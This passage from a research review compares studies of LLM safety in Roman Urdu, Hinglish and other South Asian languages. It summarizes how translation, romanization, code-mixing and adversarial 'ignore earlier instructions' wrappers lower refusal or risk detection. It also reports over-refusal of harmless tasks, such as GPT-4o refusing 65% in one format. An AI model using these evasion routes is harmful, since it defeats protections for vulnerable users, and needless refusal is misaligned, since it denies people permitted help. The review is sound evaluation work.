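Roman Urdu closely resembles the Hinglish in Aswal and Jaiswal's prompts, because everyday Hindi and Urdu are largely mutually intelligible and the Latin alphabet removes the difference in script. For *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) wrote 400 messages in three versions: English, Roman Urdu mixed with some English, and pure Roman Urdu. Each of four topics had 100 messages: passive suicidal thoughts, psychological distress, threats and emotional manipulation. Three bilingual speakers checked every sentence, and the researchers lightly standardized the spelling.

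Jamil and Rafi asked seven models whether each message contained a safety risk and had them answer only yes or no. They did not try to jailbreak the models. The table shows the share of messages each model flagged.

| Model | All: English | All: mixed | All: pure Roman Urdu | Suicidal: English | Suicidal: mixed | Suicidal: pure Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
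| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Jamil and Rafi's overall figures don't support their claim that detection is consistently best in English. GPT-4o-mini flagged more messages in both forms of Roman Urdu than in English, and GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Grok did slightly better in pure Roman Urdu than in English. Only Claude Haiku and the non-reasoning Grok did so much worse on the mixed messages than on the English ones that the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

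The evidence for suicidal messages is much stronger. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, six of the seven, flagged clearly fewer of them in mixed language than in English. All seven also did worse on the mixed messages than on pure Roman Urdu, so writing Urdu in Latin letters can't be the only problem. Something about combining the languages made the risk harder to spot, even though the mixed messages contained more English than the Roman Urdu ones.

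GPT-4o-mini held up best in Jamil and Rafi's test, yet it complied with half of Aswal and Jaiswal's misspelled requests. These results are compatible because recognizing a risk when asked to look for one is different from refusing a request. Jamil and Rafi's standardized spelling may also have made their messages easier to read. Since they included no harmless messages, a model could score well by flagging messages too readily. Some of their items are mild, such as a remark about someone who treats disagreement as needless drama, so a low overall score isn't necessarily a failure.

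*Indi-RomCoM* also reports poor detection. Most of the models it covers scored below 50% at identifying toxicity when the instructions were code-mixed.

### Native script or Latin letters

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a large benchmark, seems to contradict these findings. It tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi and Urdu. Converting prompts from native script to Latin letters lowered the average jailbreak success rate from 0.755 to 0.416. The average was 0.488 for prompts that alternated between the two scripts line by line.

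However, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared romanized text with the same language in its own script, while Aswal and Jaiswal compared Hinglish with English. Both results would hold for a model that refused most often in English, less often in romanized Hindi and least often in Hindi script.

The tasks also differ, and this matters more. The prompts behind the 0.755 and 0.416 are harmless. They are Wikipedia passages wrapped in adversarial instructions, such as to ignore earlier instructions or to use a certain output format. The model had to return a structured reply stating whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and "comply" counted as a successful jailbreak. A lower rate therefore means that the models more often declined harmless tasks or failed to produce a valid reply, which the scoring treated as abstaining. Romanization may simply have confused them.

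The reply format produces many refusals by itself. GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks in this format even without an adversarial wrapper. When harmless tasks had the wrapper but not the format, every model complied with at least 93% of them.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give one harmful example, a request in Odia about making a bomb. Several models answered it when it was written in Odia script but often refused it in romanized form. The romanized version contains the word "bomb" in its English spelling. If English safety training taught models to react to that word, they could have recognized it in the romanized request but missed it in Odia script. This would fit Aswal and Jaiswal's idea that familiar spellings trigger refusal, but a single example is weak support. The benchmark also can't test Aswal and Jaiswal's misspellings, because it used a standard transliteration program. Pattnayak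 and Chowdhuri acknowledge that this may miss the noisy spellings real users produce.

With harmful requests, romanization had the opposite effect. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 AdvBench requests into 17 languages and tested three models. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of the requests in native-script Hindi and 99% in romanized Hindi. This is the closest comparison with *IndicJR*, since both start from native script.

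The reported effect is probably too large to take at face value. Ifebi and colleagues removed incoherent text but counted every other response that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if the model had misunderstood the request. Romanized Chinese reached 97% on the same model, even though Chinese is hard to read without its characters because so many words sound alike. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanizing it should change little beyond the accents, yet the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75% to 0%. Something other than the script must have changed between those two conditions.

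Ifebi and colleagues argue that romanization destroys the model's internal representation of harm before it can trigger refusal. But the internal measurements they plot come from ordinary translations, so their explanation is a conjecture when applied to romanized text. It also differs from Aswal and Jaiswal's account, in which that representation survives into the middle layers. A relevance rate for the romanized prompts would help show whether Llama understood them.

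The low figure for ordinary Hindi is easier to believe. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English and between five and eight in each of five other languages, including Hindi. The difference is real but much smaller than those Banerjee and colleagues found for mixed language. Hindi in its own script doesn't seem to be a good proxy for Hinglish.

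### Other languages and newer models

Hindi is not a good proxy for neighboring languages either. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate 500 prompts about topics such as caste, religion and politics into 12 Indian and South Asian languages, all in native script. They gave the translations to ten models, and GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages. This is a strict standard, because if each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A safe answer in one language and a refusal in another also count as disagreement, although neither is harmful.

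Some models are safer in other languages than in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations, each a model at a particular sampling setting. Of these, 22 failed most often in English. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude, and together they represent at most seven models. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed signs of incomprehension, so that does not explain the difference.

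The ten languages did not include Hindi, but a second dataset did. There, too, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, though this group had eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than in the first dataset. Whether English is the least safe language therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

Newer models differ in how much less safe they are in low-resource languages, those with little training data. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) includes a rerun of MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues' main dataset, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. Llama-3.1-8B was still 17.4 percentage points less safe in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The reported gap was within one point for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the listed figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. Translation alone seems to have become much less effective against the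 best-defended chatbots.

Agents, which use tools such as web browsing, may be more exposed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports how often ten models, including Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, agreed to use a retrieval tool for a harmful request. The average rate was 46.9% in English and 67.4% across six other languages, and the rate rose for every model. A model can retrieve a page and still not give a harmful answer, but in the models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, Hindi also significantly raised the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer.

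*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which covers agents attacked over several turns of conversation, found that Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi than in English, while Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in Urdu. These results are for Hindi and Urdu, not Hinglish. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Aswal and Jaiswal's misspelling result for any model.
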